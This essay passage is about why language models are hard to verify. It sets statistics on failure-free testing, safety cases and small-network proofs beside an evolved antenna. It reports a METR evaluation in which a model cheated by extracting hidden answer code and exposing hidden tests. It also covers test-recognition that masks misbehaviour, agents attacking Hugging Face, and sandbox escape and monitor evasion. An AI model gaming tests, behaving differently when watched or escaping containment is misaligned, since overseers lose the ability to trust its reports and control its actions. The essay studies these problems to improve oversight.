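Engineers can sometimes verify a system that has too many inputs to test one by one. A 64-bit adder has about 10<sup>38</sup> pairs of inputs, but they can prove it correct because arithmetic defines the right answer for every pair. They have no comparable rule for a language model's answers. A small change in a question can also reverse the right answer. "Which of these wires is live?" and "Which of these wires is not live?" differ by one word and need opposite answers, so a correct reply to one is weak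 evidence that the model will answer the other correctly.

In some ways a network is easier to examine than Thompson's circuit. Its weights are numbers, so a copy on another computer should behave almost identically, whereas his circuit lost performance on a second chip. Researchers can also read any value inside the network without disturbing it and switch parts off exactly, as Thompson did with his clamps. They have complete access to the mechanism, but it may contain billions of weights.

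### How much a clean record shows

The three spacecraft operated for about 100 days. If all three antennas worked throughout, they accumulated 3 × 100 × 24 = 7,200 hours without a failure. Suppose each antenna fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failure in T hours is then:

P(no failure) = e<sup>−λT</sup>

The probability of seeing no failures falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. With T = 7,200 hours, that gives λ ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour, or one failure per antenna every 100 days, as the highest rate consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence. Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, about 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, is some 400,000 times lower. Three antennas would need to fly without failure for about 114,000 years to demonstrate that rate.

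The calculation generously assumes that the three antennas are independent, that the rate stays constant, and that somebody would have noticed any failure. But the antennas shared one design and could share a flaw, and a partial loss of gain could have escaped notice.

A related calculation gives the chance that a clean record will continue. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the flight, the chance of another s hours without a failure is:

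P(s more hours without failure) = T / (T + s)

After 7,200 hours without a failure, the chance of another 7,200 is only one half. Few engineers would believe the chance is that low for a bent-wire antenna, because they already know that it has no moving parts or memory, that it survived vibration tests, and that temperature changes its length by a fraction of a percent. Their confidence comes mostly from this knowledge, and the flight adds a little to it. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that testing alone cannot support a claimed failure rate as low as 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour for critical systems in general, so engineers need other grounds for it.

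Language models can build up experience much faster. Ten thousand copies running in parallel accumulate 7,200 hours of operation in 43 minutes. A billion conversations without a serious failure would put the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 3 per billion conversations. Even then, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have about two serious failures a week.

Even that limit holds only if future conversations resemble past ones. They may not if a developer connects the model to new tools or an attacker looks for the one prompt that makes it fail. Gravity and heat also stress an antenna, but nobody chooses them to exploit its weak points.

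### When the model can exploit the test

Layzell's radio receivers evolved because his test had a gap. A language model can look for further gaps while somebody is testing it, which the receivers did not do.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

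The result depends heavily on how evaluators count these attempts. Suppose Layzell's 20 runs had produced 10 real oscillators, 4 radios and 6 circuits that did nothing. His success rate would be 50 percent if he counted the radios as failures, 70 percent if he counted them as successes, and 62.5 percent if he left them out. METR made the same three calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
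|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

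METR is an outside organization, whereas most of the claims about the evolved antenna came from the people who evolved it. But METR's independence was limited, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also noticed that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR does not claim that recognizing a test made the model behave better, but that possibility would undermine any clean test record. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real situations, recognizes 90 percent of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognizes every test, they will measure zero however many tests they run. The limits calculated from failure-free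 trials hold only if the artifact behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Engineers can safely assume this about an antenna, but evaluators of a language model have to look for evidence of it.

Fewer faults in testing are always good news for an antenna, but with a neural network somebody also has to establish why the faults disappeared. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned in training to avoid detection.

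That is partly why METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. If training penalized every mention of cheating there, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes related measures in OpenAI's later training guidelines. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, and developers should track how often models recognize tests and stop training when the rate exceeds a set limit.

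### Safety cases for general-purpose models

No single test can settle whether a language model is safe enough, so some developers and researchers have turned to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases and that the debate about applying them to the most capable AI systems is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

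A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. For the antenna, the main claim might be that it will meet its gain requirement in orbit. That follows if the design met the requirement in the chamber, each flight unit matches the design, launch will not bend the wire, and heat and cold will not change the radiation pattern much. Engineers can support each step with a measurement or a calculation.

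For a language model in training, the claim might be that it will not attack computers outside the laboratory. This claim could hold because the model does not attempt such attacks, because the sandbox (an isolated environment) prevents them, or because a monitor stops them in time. Engineers can examine the sandbox like any other security system. The evidence about what the model will attempt comes mostly from watching it, so it has all the problems of testing a system that may recognize tests.

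Adding layers of protection helps, but less when the layers tend to fail together. If a sandbox and a monitor each miss one attempt in 100 and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox also lets it fool the monitor half the time, they miss one in 200.

The concern about outside computers is real, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. As The Indian Express points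 out, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not what happens once a model is in use.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on the models to act as intended. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox, which helps it find some gaps before a training run exposes them. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot judge the strength of the safety cases from a summary.

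OpenAI's reliance on containment during training resembles what Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They object that the goal of assurance tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more learned parts. They think engineers should resist this shift and assess the whole system, including whatever limits the damage when the learned part is wrong. The antenna's managers could accept a new component partly because they knew what the rest of the spacecraft did. A general-purpose model is harder to treat this way, because a developer cannot write one safety case for a model that may draft letters for one customer and operate a computer network for another.

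### Networks with narrow jobs

Chatbots are a minority of neural networks, and some of the others resemble the antenna much more closely. Suppose a network takes five sensor readings and recommends one of a few manoeuvres. If each reading can have 100 values, there are 10<sup>10</sup> combinations, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under three hours. An engineer can specify which recommendations are unacceptable in each situation, and the network's inputs do not indicate whether it is in a test or in flight.

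Engineers can sometimes go further and prove that such a network will never break a rule. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

- a = x − y if that is positive, otherwise 0
- b = y − x if that is positive, otherwise 0
- output = a + b

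Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. Both a and b can be as high as 1, so this method shows only that the output is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the rule.

A slower method is to consider each case in turn. If x is at least y, then b is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, then a is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The rule therefore holds for every input, including the infinitely many between any two test points.

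Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A solver can rule out large groups of cases at once, as it does with circuits, and the quick method settles many of the rest. But the difficulty can grow steeply with size, so such proofs are most practical for small networks.

An engineer can write "output no greater than 1.5" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "gives no dangerous advice". This is a more basic obstacle to verifying a language model than its size, because without a formula even an unlimited solver would have nothing to prove. Engineers could still prove narrower facts, such as that a tiny change in one internal value cannot alter the next token, but those proofs would be little help in judging whether the advice was sound.

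A narrow job does not guarantee a small problem either. There are about 10<sup>1,888</sup> possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, far more than there are 100-token prompts. The runway detector from the previous section has one clear job, but no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a runway. Engineers therefore can't check it with a short list of measurements, as they could the antenna, although it has a clearer specification than a chatbot and probably would not detect that it was being tested. The comparison with the antenna is strongest for networks with few inputs and a written rule for what each output should be.

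### Practices that transfer

Margins are useful whenever people choose a winner from many candidates. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that are all truly 95 percent accurate and tests each on its own 1,000 images. By luck alone, the best will score about 96.3 percent. If the team needs 96 percent, it would accept a network that falls short. It can protect itself by demanding a higher score, as the antenna's designers did, or by testing the winner again on new images. With a language model, these protections work for anything the team can measure, such as the share of arithmetic problems it solves, but not for requirements nobody has written down.

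Varying the test conditions also carries over, especially if the score reflects the worst condition. Thompson and Layzell scored each circuit by its worst result on four chips. Suppose a vision system is right on 98 percent of clear images and 60 percent of rainy ones, and only one image in 20 shows rain. Its average is about 96 percent, which hides the failure in rain. Testers can use the same method to compare a language model's results across languages or kinds of user, but they have to think of the categories.

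A second, independent model of behaviour is harder to find for a neural network than for an antenna. NASA's team could check its antenna with another simulator because both programs calculated the same physics in different ways. An engineer can still check a network's prediction of the load on a wing against a structural calculation. Developers often use one language model to grade another, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two simulators.

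Targeted analysis may transfer best, because researchers can inspect every number in a network. Thompson and Layzell could argue that their circuit was unlikely to develop faults after long use, since each high input reset its logic. This argument is stronger for a network with fixed weights and no memory between inputs, because its behaviour cannot drift, though the kinds of input it receives may change. The argument fails for a language model that keeps notes or works for days on one task, because its earlier output becomes part of its later input. A developer can restore some of the protection by clearing that record at intervals, but this also discards useful information.

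A fallback can also work for neural networks, if something simpler can recognize a bad result and take over in time. On NASA's F-15, the pilot or a monitor could switch back to conventional controls. A company that uses a language model to sort letters can send doubtful cases to a clerk. A fallback is harder to provide for an agent that sends commands to other people's computers, because switching the agent off does not undo what it has already done. The guidelines that The Indian Express describes therefore call for live monitoring that alerts a person on duty and automatically pauses a training run before harm occurs. The monitor has to recognize a dangerous command before it takes effect, so engineers need to test it against both ordinary mistakes and attempts to evade it.
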